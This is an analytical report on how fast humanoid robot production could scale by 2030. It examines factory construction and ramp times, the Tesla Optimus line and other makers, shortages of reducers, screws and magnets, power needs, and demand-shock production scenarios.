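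The comparison holds well for hardware costs but less well for usefulness. Early solar panels already produced the same electricity as any other power source, so buyers needed only a lower price. Buyers of humanoids also need the robots to work faster and with less help. In the example, halving the price of a $10,000 robot would lower the cost of its work by about $1.30 an hour, while doubling its pace would save more than $5. Subsidies for data-collection centres could help make robots faster and more independent if the recordings improve their software, but subsidies for dancing robots mostly make the bodies cheaper.

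A bubble could also ruin many investors without stopping the spread of robots, because bankrupt makers leave behind trained engineers, cheaper parts and factories that a stronger company can buy. But if investors lost confidence in 2028, makers might cancel the plants due to open over the next two years, and a recovery in 2030 would come too late to replace their output. If software improved enough before 2028 for employers to place large repeat orders, investors would probably finance the expansion quickly, and the limit would then be how fast companies could build factories.

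## How long does it take to build a robot factory and bring it to full output?

A company that decided today to make a million humanoids a year would probably need between 18 months and more than three years to reach that rate. In China, or where the company can convert a car factory, preparing the plant takes about half that time or less. Most of the rest is spent on the ramp, the period when output rises from a new line's first robots to its planned rate.

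The lead time starts with putting up a building that has power and access for lorries. The company also has to order its machines, wait for them and install them. Engineers then qualify the process by running it repeatedly until they can show that it makes robots within the required tolerances. Meanwhile, the company hires and trains operators and technicians. The ramp begins after all these steps are complete.

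Much of this work can overlap. A company can order machines before the building has a roof, and new staff can practise at another plant. The ramp to full output is harder to start early, because engineers learn most from running the finished line.

Announcements often group these stages together. In Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), "construction" includes installing tools as well as putting up the building. Tesla also warns that new limitations may appear as output approaches capacity.

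### Building and equipping the plant

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new plant in China would take 6 to 9 months, assuming huge demand and no limit on spending. Plants there usually take 10 to 12 months, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Their main example of a fast project is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They consider it a good guide because car assembly is mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most other factory work is.

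The eight months don't include the work before groundbreaking, such as choosing a site and getting permits, and trial production means only the first few cars. Tesla took several years to expand the Shanghai plant to its current capacity of more than 950,000 cars a year.

Converting a car plant saves time because the building, power supply and many of the workers are already there. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full conversion takes 6 to 10 months in the United States. They say Ford switched 3 million square feet at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Conversion saves less time in China, because companies there can build new plants almost as quickly.

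Ford's conversion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 8 to 10 months were still only planned when Denain and Rivière published their study in April 2026. Ford announced the project in August 2025 and planned to launch the first vehicle, an electric pickup, in 2027, so the whole project would take at least 16 months.

Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, is a better example. Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars there in early May 2026 and cleared the old lines in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. By 21 October, about five and a half months after car production stopped, it was making humanoids in the same space. But the company had been planning a line for a million robots a year since at least October 2025. It also makes nearly all of its robot production equipment in-house (凤凰网科技, *特斯拉2026年股东大会*, 2026),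 which a start-up couldn't do.

### Why the ramp can take longer than construction

A production line is only as fast as its slowest station. Suppose 149 stations can each handle 100 robots a day and one can handle 10. The line makes 10 robots a day until engineers fix that station, and then the next-slowest one limits output. Engineers can't find all these limits in advance because some appear only at higher speeds.

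Small error rates at each station also compound. If a robot passes through n stations and each does its work correctly with probability p, the share of robots without a fault is p^n. With 150 stations that each work correctly 99% of the time, only 22% of robots have no faults, and someone has to find and repair the faults in the rest. At 99.9%, the share without faults rises to 86%.

Figure's BotQ factory has more than 150 networked workstations, and over 80% of its robots pass without rework, according to Robotics & Automation News. If every robot went through 150 stations, an 80% pass rate would require each station to get its step right about 99.85% of the time. Figure inspects the robots at more than 50 points during assembly and runs over 80 tests at the end of the line. It also has them squat and jog for thousands of cycles to expose early failures. These are the company's own figures,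 which outsiders can't verify.

A missing part can also stop the production line. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in July 2026 that there was no existing supply chain for the company's humanoid, Optimus, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself, according to a transcript from AllMind AI. He expected the early production ramp to be "quite flat and long because of the newness of the parts". Each supplier of a new part also has to increase its output, and the slowest can hold back the robot maker.

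As a new factory ramps up, its output tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while engineers remove the early faults, then steeply, and levelling off near capacity. Changing the robot's design during the ramp undoes part of this work. For example, a new hand may need different tools and suppliers, and engineers have to requalify the stations that install it. Makers of mature products can avoid this by freezing the design, but humanoid makers are still finding out which parts break.

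### Tesla's Optimus line

Tesla has come close to its schedule for the factory, but the robot isn't ready. On an earnings call on 21 October 2026, Musk said that early production of Optimus had begun at Fremont, on a line designed for a million robots a year. Most of the equipment was in place. He thought reaching 20,000 robots a week, about the same rate, would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer" (Asianet Newsable, *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance*, 2026). Even by Musk's estimate, reaching full output would take more than twice as long as converting the plant.

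*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), an article on the electric-vehicle site Electrek, gives the fullest account of what remains to be done. Musk said the AI, electromechanical design and reliability all needed more work, including making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. An Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts, along with custom gears that may not be reliable enough. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear. Musk expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027, when Tesla plans its first deliveries to outside companies. Those robots would do industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock.

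The factory also needs a lot of debugging. About 10,000 components and production details still have to work properly, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

Tesla has millions of cars collecting driving data but no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. This gives Tesla a use for its early robots before they are good enough to sell. At 1,000 robots a week, the line would take 10 to 20 weeks to build enough for the academy.

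Tesla hasn't said how many robots it has built (Tesla Mag, *Optimus*, 2026). *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the best available numbers, which come from a report by the technology publication The Information. Output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, and managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Most of the robots stayed inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Those working in its factories did specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

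If Tesla made 300 humanoids a week, it would make nearly as many in a year as all manufacturers shipped in 2025. Trackers that count only sales to outside customers would miss almost all of them, so shipments are a poor guide to how fast production capacity is growing.

If output grows by the same percentage each week during 2027, from 1,000 robots a week to the year-end target of 20,000, Tesla will build about 330,000 robots that year. The academy needs at most 20,000, and outside deliveries don't start until around the end of the year. Tesla's own factories would have to take most of the other 310,000, before the company has solved the problems with hands and durability. It seems more likely that output will stay low for most of 2027 and rise later, or that Tesla will reach the target late.

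Tesla's earlier dates for the factory also held up better than those for the robot. In October 2025, Musk planned to have a million-unit line by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). In January 2026, Tesla said the first line would start before the end of the year, and it did. But Musk had also predicted 5,000 robots in 2025, a target he probably missed, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026). At the annual meeting in December 2026, he expected to make a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). That date had not changed since October 2026, but that was only six weeks earlier.

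In its third-quarter shareholder letter, Tesla claimed to have "proven" that its manufacturing process suits a commercial product. That claim is hard to reconcile with The Information's report that the version now in production isn't the one Tesla plans to sell. The commercial version still has to pass stricter durability tests. If it has a different hand or different gears, Tesla will have to repeat part of the production ramp-up.

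More money probably wouldn't help much at this stage. Tesla had more than $45 billion in cash and investments at the end of September 2026, and cut its planned capital spending for the year from over $25 billion to about $20 billion. Tesla can buy more machines, but its engineers still need time to find out why a finger or a gear fails.

### Agibot, Figure, Agility and Boston Dynamics

Agibot has the strongest record of making humanoids in quantity. It had built 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times. It shipped 9,700 of these in the first half of 2026, or roughly 370 a week, according to Counterpoint's figures. Tesla's target of 20,000 a week is 54 times that rate. Agibot told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production and setting up supply chains and quality control are "entirely separate challenges".

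Figure says it went from one robot a day to one an hour in less than 120 days. The company calls this a 24-fold increase, which is true only if the factory runs day and night, since a single eight-hour shift would produce only eight robots a day. Figure had built only a little over 350 robots of this model, about two weeks' output at one an hour around the clock. The claim shows that the line can reach that speed, but not that Figure can keep it up for a year.

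Agility's RoboFab plant is the clearest example of a factory that has barely begun to increase its output. It makes an estimated 150 to 500 robots a year, at most a twentieth of its target. Low demand could explain this just as well as production problems could, because Agility rents out its robots and has little reason to build them before it has customers.

| Maker | Estimated or reported output per week | Planned output per week |
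|---|---|---|
| Tesla | several hundred (August 2026) | 20,000 |
| Agibot | about 370 (shipments, first half of 2026) | no figure |
| Figure | 40 to 168, depending on working hours | no figure |
| Agility | 3 to 10 | about 190 |
| Boston Dynamics | no figure | up to about 580 (2028) |

Hyundai's Boston Dynamics has a much more modest goal than Tesla. It could make 30,000 Atlas robots in 2028, or about 580 a week. To reach that total, the line would have to run at full rate from January. If output instead rose 20-fold during 2028, in a ramp like the one Tesla hopes for, the company would make fewer than 10,000. Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese car maker XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla, although both face the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

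### When a plant would have to start

An owner who wants a plant at full output by the end of 2030 has to start work well before then. The table adds Tesla's minimum ramp time of one year to the construction times from Denain and Rivière.

| Type of plant | Time to first output | Latest start for full output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| New plant in China, at best | 6 to 9 months | April to July 2029 |
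| New plant in China, usual case | 10 to 12 months | January to March 2029 |
| Converted American car plant | 6 to 10 months | March to July 2029 |
| New plant in most Western countries | 2 years or more | January 2028 or earlier |

A two-year ramp would move all these dates a year earlier. For a new Western plant, the deadline would then be January 2027.

Plants that started this late would add fairly little to the number of robots in use by 2030. One designed for a million robots a year would make only about 330,000 during a one-year, 20-fold ramp. To also deliver a full million by the end of 2030, it would have to start a year earlier than the table shows. But a company that copies a line it already runs well should ramp the second one faster, because it has found most of the faults. The timetable therefore depends most on the first few large plants, and Tesla's is the first of its size.

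### How much space and how many workers?

Making millions of humanoids a year would take a lot of factory space, but not an impossible amount. Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant with a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it could actually make 60% of that, or 6,000, which is about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making ten million robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor, or roughly 10 square kilometres.

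They compare this with 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which implies about 5.5 million square feet each. But Tesla advertises more than 10 million square feet of factory floor there, so the right number is about 11 plants. Their figure may be closer to the space Tesla uses for making cars, since the plant also makes battery cells. The plant has capacity for more than 500,000 vehicles a year, which would need about 5 million square feet at a car factory's typical output of 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year.

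The density is a bigger source of uncertainty. RoboFab's actual output is 0.002 to 0.007 robots per square foot, so the 0.09 figure depends on a target that Agility is far from reaching. Car plants have a similar density to the target, which gives the figure some support.

Tesla's plans imply that robot factories can make far more per square foot than Denain and Rivière's figure of 0.09 robots a year. At that density, making a million robots a year would take 11 million square feet, more than Tesla advertises for its whole Texas plant. Yet Tesla is fitting its line into the part of its Fremont plant that used to make two low-volume cars. A denser factory is plausible because a standing humanoid takes up far less room than a car, but nobody has run one at a million robots a year. Tesla is also building a second Optimus plant in Texas, with a target of 10 million robots a year, according to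 StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). At Denain and Rivière's density, that plant alone would need all 110 million square feet.

Their staffing estimates are rougher. They assume that building each of the 20 plants takes 2,000 people, or 40,000 in all. Building 11 such plants would take 22,000. They estimate that running the 20 plants would take 40,000 to 120,000 workers, because battery factories employ about as many people in operation as in construction, and car plants employ two to three times as many.

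It isn't clear why the size of a construction crew should predict the number of operators. Another way to check the estimate is to calculate the labour per robot. At 1,800 hours per worker per year, 120,000 people making 10 million robots a year would spend about 22 hours on each one, and 40,000 people would spend about 7. Seven hours seems very low for a machine with dozens of motors, unless robots do most of the assembly.

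RoboFab's planned staffing implies a much higher number. Agility expects to employ 500 people there. At the same ratio of staff to floor space, 110 million square feet would need about 786,000 workers, or roughly 140 hours of labor per robot. Denain and Rivière give this comparison less weight because large plants usually need fewer people per robot. They are probably right, but the number could still be well above 120,000. None of these estimates includes the people who make motors, reducers and other parts at separate factories.

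Denain and Rivière point out that most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, so companies could train operators while building the plant. Engineers who can get a new kind of line working are harder to find. Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and Model X lines to Optimus, along with dozens more from the Model Y. Most robot start-ups have no car plant to draw on, and if companies opened many large factories at once, they would compete for the same engineers.

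## Which components and infrastructure would run short first?

A shortage of parts may limit output even once enough robot factories are running. Denain and Rivière estimate that reducers are the scarcest part, and that the world makes only enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Electricity is much less of a problem, because a million working humanoids would draw roughly as much power as Tesla plans to use for AI training.

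### How a component ceiling works

Denain and Rivière calculate the maximum number of robots that the supply of each part allows per year by dividing the world's yearly output of that part by the number each robot needs. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, for example, and a typical humanoid has six, so there are enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. The part that allows the fewest robots limits how many can be completed.

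| Type of reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Ceiling, humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 (implied by the ceiling) | 1,000,000 |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the world's entire supply of reducers, but makers of industrial robots and other machines need them too. If humanoid makers got only a fifth of the planetary reducers, they could build 100,000 robots a year. Quadrupeds also use planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière's figures imply four per quadruped, so the 81,000 quadrupeds made in 2025 used enough for 54,000 humanoids.

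If humanoid shipments reach 54,000 in 2026 and triple every year, they will be about 486,000 in 2028, close to the limit set by current reducer capacity. If only a fifth of the reducers were available, shipments would hit the limit in 2027. Both dates assume that reducer makers add no capacity, but they are already expanding.

Robot designers can also replace one type of reducer with another. The robot in the table needs 22 reducers, and the world makes 17 million of all three types combined, so even if the types were completely interchangeable, the ceiling would rise only to about 770,000 robots.

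### How reducers work and why they are hard to make

In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a small central gear. Several "planet" gears surround it and roll around the inside of a toothed ring, and the frame that holds them turns the joint. If the ring stays still, the reduction is the number of teeth on the ring divided by the number on the central gear, plus 1, so a 72-tooth ring and an 18-tooth central gear reduce the speed to a fifth. Planetary reducers are cheap and efficient, but small gaps between the teeth leave some play in the joint, called backlash. Humanoids use them in joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs.

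In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft pushes a disc with rounded lobes around the inside of a ring of pins. The disc has one lobe fewer than the ring has pins, so each turn of the shaft rotates the disc backward by one lobe. A disc with 39 lobes therefore turns at 1/39 of the shaft's speed. Many lobes press on the pins at once, which helps the reducer survive shocks. Humanoid robots often have this type of reducer in their elbows.

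In a strain wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive, an oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup and bends it so that its teeth mesh with a rigid ring on two sides. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so the cup moves back by two teeth each time the plug turns once. A cup with 200 teeth therefore reduces the speed to a hundredth in one compact stage, which suits wrists and other places with little room. Kollmorgen, which sells parts for robot joints, says in its paper *Building Humanoid Robots* (2023) that this design has zero backlash.

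The cup bends twice with each turn of the motor. If the motor averages 1,000 turns a minute, the cup bends about 600 million times in 5,000 hours, a year of two-shift work. A tiny flaw in the steel or the teeth can grow into a crack long before then.

Manufacturers have to make reducer teeth accurate to within micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* says that adding capacity to make strain wave reducers requires special tools, measuring equipment and a long qualification process. Customers also order many different versions, and SemiAnalysis blames this customisation for much of the difficulty of making robot gearboxes. It reports that the Japanese company Nabtesco supplies nearly 60% of the gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots. Still, Denain and Rivière point out that computer chips need accuracy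 in nanometres, a thousand times finer, and clean rooms, which reducers don't need.

### How reliable are the reducer figures?

The figure of 12 million strain wave reducers looks too high. Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker, has about 15% of the world market, according to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*. It sold 476 million yuan worth of these reducers in 2025, according to the broker's note *战略卡位具身智能，营收净利表现亮眼* (2026). If the world made 12 million, the average price would be about 265 yuan, or less than $40, which seems very low for a part that McKinsey describes as expensive. At an average of 1,000 yuan, the world would have made only about 3.2 million, enough for roughly 260,000 humanoids. Strain wave reducers would then be scarcer than the other two types. The 12 million could include simpler reducers for cars and other products, which humanoid makers may not be able to use.

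Other analysts disagree about whether reducers are scarce. SemiAnalysis says motors and gearboxes are "not in short supply", while Roland Berger reports long waits for strain wave reducers and powerful motors even in pilot programmes. Both can be right, because SemiAnalysis was mostly describing established industrial robots, whose makers place large, regular orders. A start-up that needs a few hundred reducers of a new design may wait months even when standard ones are plentiful.

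Planetary reducers don't seem to be scarce yet. The Japanese manufacturer Harmonic Drive Systems wrote down its planetary-reducer business by 394 million yen in the year to March 2026, according to Envalith. Companies usually do this when they expect an asset to earn less than they had hoped, which would be odd during a severe shortage.

Humanoid production also appears to be rising without exhausting the supply. An official at China's industry ministry expected the country to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Adamas Intelligence's *China humanoid robot output to top 100,000 units in 2026*. At six planetary reducers each, those robots would take a fifth of the world's supply. But this forecast is about twice the shipments Counterpoint's figures suggest, and it probably includes many small models with cheaper gears.

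### Screws, sensors and motors

Production of most of the other specialised parts could support more than a million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think their production estimates for these parts are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little data.

| Part | What it does | Ceiling, humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor | Measures the twisting force on a joint | 1.25 million |
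| High-resolution encoder | Measures the angle of a joint | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a powerful push | 1.5 million |
| Ball screw | Does the same for lighter loads, using rolling balls | 2.5 million |
| Lead screw | Does the same with a simple sliding thread | 2.5 million |
| Motion controller | Directs the motors | 3.75 million |
| Servo motor | Moves the joint and corrects its own position | about 4.5 million |

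The roller screw is the part most likely to run short sooner than this table suggests. It is a threaded shaft inside a nut, with small threaded rollers between them that share the load. According to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report*, roller screws are better than rotary joints for knees and ankles, which carry heavy loads over a short distance. McKinsey considers them an even greater risk than strain wave reducers, because few companies make them and robot designers have few alternatives.

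Existing roller screws may also be unsuitable for robots. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* estimates that manufacturers made only about 15,700 roller screws for humanoids in 2025 and had capacity for 19,000. At four per robot, one for each knee and ankle, 19,000 would be enough for fewer than 5,000 humanoids. The estimate comes from a seller of market reports and may be unreliable. But if it is roughly right, most of the 16,000 or so humanoids shipped that year had no roller screws. Demand for the screws could rise much faster than the number of robots if buyers switch from light robots used for entertainment to ones that lift heavy boxes.

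Six-axis torque sensors measure forces and twists in every direction. McKinsey says technicians have to calibrate them with little help from automation. Car makers and electronics companies buy few of them, so robot makers can't rely on another large industry to expand the supply.

Cameras, bearings, wiring, simple motion sensors and batteries are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries. A million humanoids with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would need 0.1% of that battery output. A single company can still run short. Tesla said in October 2026 that batteries were limiting its vehicle production, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). But a million humanoids would use only the batteries that would otherwise go into about 27,000 cars with 75-kilowatt-hour packs.

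### What dexterous hands would change

Denain and Rivière's estimate is for a cheap to mid-range robot with simple hands. They warn that demand for reducers could triple or more if makers copy Tesla, whose current Optimus has "roughly 50 actuators per hand". That figure probably covers both hands, since McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the robot's body and 50 in its hands. TeslaMagz's description of a Tesla patent gives 25 for each arm. The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors* reports 22 independent movements in the hand and three in the forearm, also 25 in total.

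With the lower number, Optimus has 78 actuators instead of 128. It could still need more than three times as many reducers, 72 instead of 22, if each of the 50 hand actuators needed its own. If all 50 were strain wave reducers, the supply of that type would be enough for at most about 190,000 humanoids, down from a million. This estimate is rough because finger reducers are much smaller than those in other joints. Suppliers may need new production lines for them, even if they have spare capacity for larger ones.

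A factory making a million of these robots a year would need 50 million hand actuators. The Chinese supplier EYOU has an automated line that makes 100,000 robot joints a year and plans to reach 300,000, according to hotel.report's *Chinese company launches automated production line for robot joints*. At 28 joints per robot, 300,000 would be enough for the bodies of about 10,700 robots a year.

Tesla is already having trouble making several hundred robots a week. Lambert reports that its suppliers can't maintain quality as volumes rise. The hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts, and workers still do much of the assembly manually, according to Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*. Some touch sensors have also failed, so Tesla is developing a replaceable "sensing glove" so it won't have to replace the whole hand. At 300 robots a week,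 Tesla makes about 3% of the 500,000 a year that world reducer output could support, so a company can run short of good parts long before reducers run out worldwide.

Denain and Rivière expect near-term demand to come mostly from logistics and light manufacturing, which can largely avoid this problem by using simple grippers.

### How fast can suppliers expand?

Denain and Rivière expect current expansion plans to at least double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, enough for about 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 million to 15 million. To quadruple between 2025 and 2030, output would have to grow 32% a year. Leaderdrive's reducer revenue grew 46% in 2025, although a company can also increase its sales by winning customers from competitors.

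Increasing output 10- to 30-fold would be much harder. If output had doubled by the end of 2027 and a demand shock then hit, suppliers would have to increase it another 5- to 15-fold within three years, or 1.7- to 2.5-fold every year. Denain and Rivière think relief would begin only after the first year or so, so output would have to grow even faster after that.

A new manufacturing method could ease a shortage of strain wave reducers. The German car-parts maker Schaeffler will be ready to mass-produce them for humanoids in 2027, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). Most manufacturers cut the teeth by removing metal, but Schaeffler presses the part into shape. It says this shortens key steps from minutes to seconds and cuts manufacturing costs by more than 25% and material use by more than 75%. If a five-minute step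 took ten seconds, one machine could do the work of 30. Schaeffler has made more than 2 million such reducers over ten years, mostly for cars, so the method is well tested, but the company still has to show that the reducers last in a humanoid's joints.

Other developers are trying to use cheaper materials or fewer types of parts. Harmonic Drive Systems agreed in September 2026 to develop a resin strain wave reducer with the parts maker NPR-RIKEN, according to Daiwa Investor Relations. The research robot in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) has 3D-printed cycloidal gears, but these are less stiff than metal ones and wear out sooner. Figure's patents describe a robot with 42 actuators of only seven types, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. A million of these robots would need an average of six million actuators of each type, enough to justify highly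 automated production lines.

But suppliers have good reasons to hesitate. They want large orders before they build the plants that would make parts cheap, and robot makers are waiting for cheap parts before they commit to such orders. Harmonic Drive Systems had aimed for 10 billion yen of humanoid sales in the year to March 2027. By November 2025, it expected orders of only 2.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026 and said they might double or triple the following year, according to *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). Even tripling would leave orders a quarter below the old sales target, so a plant built to meet that target would have had idle machines.

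Large orders from robot makers would make it less risky for component suppliers to expand. TrendForce (2026) reports that Unitree has committed to capacity for 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year, and expects this to encourage investment in joints, hands and sensors. At that capacity, Unitree would need about 910,000 planetary reducers a year, or 30% of world output, based on Denain and Rivière's counts per robot. Its small robots may need less precise reducers.

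Suppliers will find it hard to time new capacity because robot designs are still changing. Roland Berger expects hardware designs to settle around 2028 or 2029 and supply chains to mature after that. It says most suppliers of smaller parts are still testing and need at least one or two years to reach mass production. If those suppliers waited for stable designs, their new capacity would arrive around 2030, too late to add many robots by the end of that year. Large capacity by 2030 therefore depends on suppliers investing before they know exactly which parts robot makers will want.

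### Magnets and export controls

Denain and Rivière's ceilings don't account for a government stopping a part at the border. The most exposed part is the neodymium magnet, which makes an electric motor strong for its weight. According to McKinsey, China mines 69% of the world's rare earths and has 90% of the capacity for refining them and making magnets.

The quantity of magnets is not a problem. If each humanoid needed 3 kilograms, a million would need 3,000 tonnes. SemiAnalysis has heard that China can make 250,000 to 275,000 tons a year, so this would be little more than 1% of its capacity. Ten million humanoids would need about 12%, although car and wind-turbine makers would compete for the supply.

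Western makers face a risk because China requires export licences for magnets. McKinsey says recent changes to these licences have made supplies less predictable, and that Musk has acknowledged an effect on Optimus production. A delay of a few months can stop a factory even when magnets are plentiful in China. Companies could build up stocks when licences allow, since the magnets for 100,000 robots would weigh about 300 tonnes and fit on about a dozen large lorries. But they can't quickly replace Chinese supply altogether. SemiAnalysis estimates that it takes five to ten years to establish high-volume production elsewhere.

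Roland Berger says American restrictions on foreign technology could also exclude Chinese suppliers of 13 critical components, and that such controls can make critical components two to three times as expensive. Western robot makers could therefore face shortages while Chinese competitors have all the parts they need. Since Chinese companies already make about 95% of humanoids, trade controls would probably affect where robots are built and sold more than how many are made worldwide.

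### Onboard computers and memory

A humanoid needs a fairly powerful onboard computer, because a slow connection to a distant data centre could make it react too late. Roland Berger says the computer must perform more than 200 trillion operations a second. Most makers buy a ready-made one, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series. McKinsey sees little shortage of the parts. It is harder to combine them into a system that controls dozens of joints quickly and stays safe when something fails.

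Memory chips may be harder to get. The chief executive of SK Hynix, one of the largest makers, expects the current shortage to last through 2030, Reuters reported in August 2026. A million robots with 128 gigabytes of memory each would use the same amount as 16 million phones with 8 gigabytes each, which is a little over 1% of the phones sold in a year. Chipmakers could supply that much, but robot makers would have to outbid data-centre companies that place far larger orders. They would probably pay more and wait longer. The higher price would matter most for cheap robots, since even an extra $1,000 for memory would add only 1% to the price of a $100,000 industrial humanoid.

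### Electricity, charging and data centres

Robots themselves use little electricity. If a humanoid draws an average of 500 watts while working, including charging losses, a million working at once would need 500 megawatts. If each worked 5,000 hours a year, together they would use 2.5 terawatt-hours annually, less than 0.01% of the world's electricity. A hundred million robots would use 250 terawatt-hours, still under 1%.

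Employers could usually charge robots from a building's existing electricity supply. The Digit 5 charges for nine minutes for every 90 minutes of work. On that schedule, a robot that averages 500 watts would need about 5 kilowatts while it charges. If 100 robots charged at once, they would draw 500 kilowatts, which could overload a small warehouse's supply. If they took turns, only about nine would charge at a time and draw roughly 45 kilowatts in total, less than many fast chargers for a single car.

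Frequent charging also wears out batteries. On that schedule, a robot working two shifts would charge about 3,000 times a year. Roland Berger warns that even charging in 30 to 60 minutes shortens battery life, so employers may have to buy new batteries often or swap in spares that have been charged slowly.

Data centres need much more power in one place than robots do. Tesla expected to have 400 megawatts of computing for AI training by the end of 2026, according to ETV Bharat. That is close to the peak demand of a million robots, although Tesla also uses this computing for its cars. Companies can copy a trained model to any number of robots, so training doesn't have to grow in proportion to the fleet.

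If data centres controlled the robots, the computing needed would grow with the number of robots at work. If each robot needed one AI chip that drew a kilowatt, including cooling, a million robots would need a gigawatt for computing, twice what their bodies would draw. Sharing each chip among five robots would cut this to 200 megawatts. Most makers avoid the problem by running the control software on the robot.

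The electricity grid could still delay training. A 400-megawatt data centre uses as much power as about 330,000 American homes, and in many places a utility needs years to connect one. Tesla says grid constraints are increasing demand for its large batteries, though it has an interest in saying so. Robot developers will have to compete with the rest of the AI industry for grid connections, while a warehouse that buys 100 robots can usually plug them into its existing supply.

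## How many humanoids could be built by 2030 if demand surged?

If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, the world's factories could probably make 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière base this range on the limits on factories and parts. Their comparison with past surges in production suggests higher rates, up to about 30 million a year, but uses more generous assumptions.

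Both estimates assume a demand shock, a sudden and large rise in how many robots buyers want. In this scenario, humanoids or robot arms on wheels learn to do most of the manual tasks people can do, and money stops being a constraint. Ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, without superhuman AI or much help from robots that build other robots. Denain and Rivière estimate what industry could do in that case, but they don't put a probability on the shock, so their numbers aren't a forecast.

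### Six earlier surges

Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after six shocks. In the table, a multiplier of 1.25 means output rose 25% a year. The last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
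| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

The paper concludes that a shock makes the yearly multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large "in the most comparable cases". Four of the six cases fall within that range, while rubber is far above it and drones are below it.

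It makes sense to leave out rubber because the United States made almost none before the war, so the growth rate before the shock is not very informative. Even with huge government funding, the country needed four years to build the industry.

The drone figure is harder to interpret. Production of FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that the pilot steers through an onboard camera, began in small workshops and reached more than 2 million a year. That seems much faster than growth of 32% a year. The world total may hide some of the wartime growth because it includes makers that the war hardly affected.

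### From 200,000 to 30 million a year

Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production reaches a rate of 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and that its doubling time has lengthened to nine months by then. The starting point looks reasonable. Manufacturers shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 64,000. To reach 200,000 by the end of 2027, they would have to double that rate about every ten months, slightly slower than that quarter's pace of doubling every eight months.

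A nine-month doubling time means that output grows by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.52, each year. If the shock multiplies this factor by a, the production rate after three years is:

200,000 × (2.52 × a)³

With a = 1.4, annual output grows 3.5-fold each year and reaches 8.8 million humanoids. With a = 2.2, it grows 5.5-fold each year and reaches 34 million. Denain and Rivière round this range to 10 to 30 million a year. Without a shock (a = 1), annual output would still reach 3.2 million.

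The result depends heavily on the growth rate before the shock, because the calculation cubes it. If production had been doubling every 12 months, the same starting point would lead to 4.4 to 17 million humanoids a year. If it had been doubling every six months, as it did from 2022 to 2025, the range would be 35 to 136 million. Even without a shock, extending the six-month trend, which Denain and Rivière consider anomalous, would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031.

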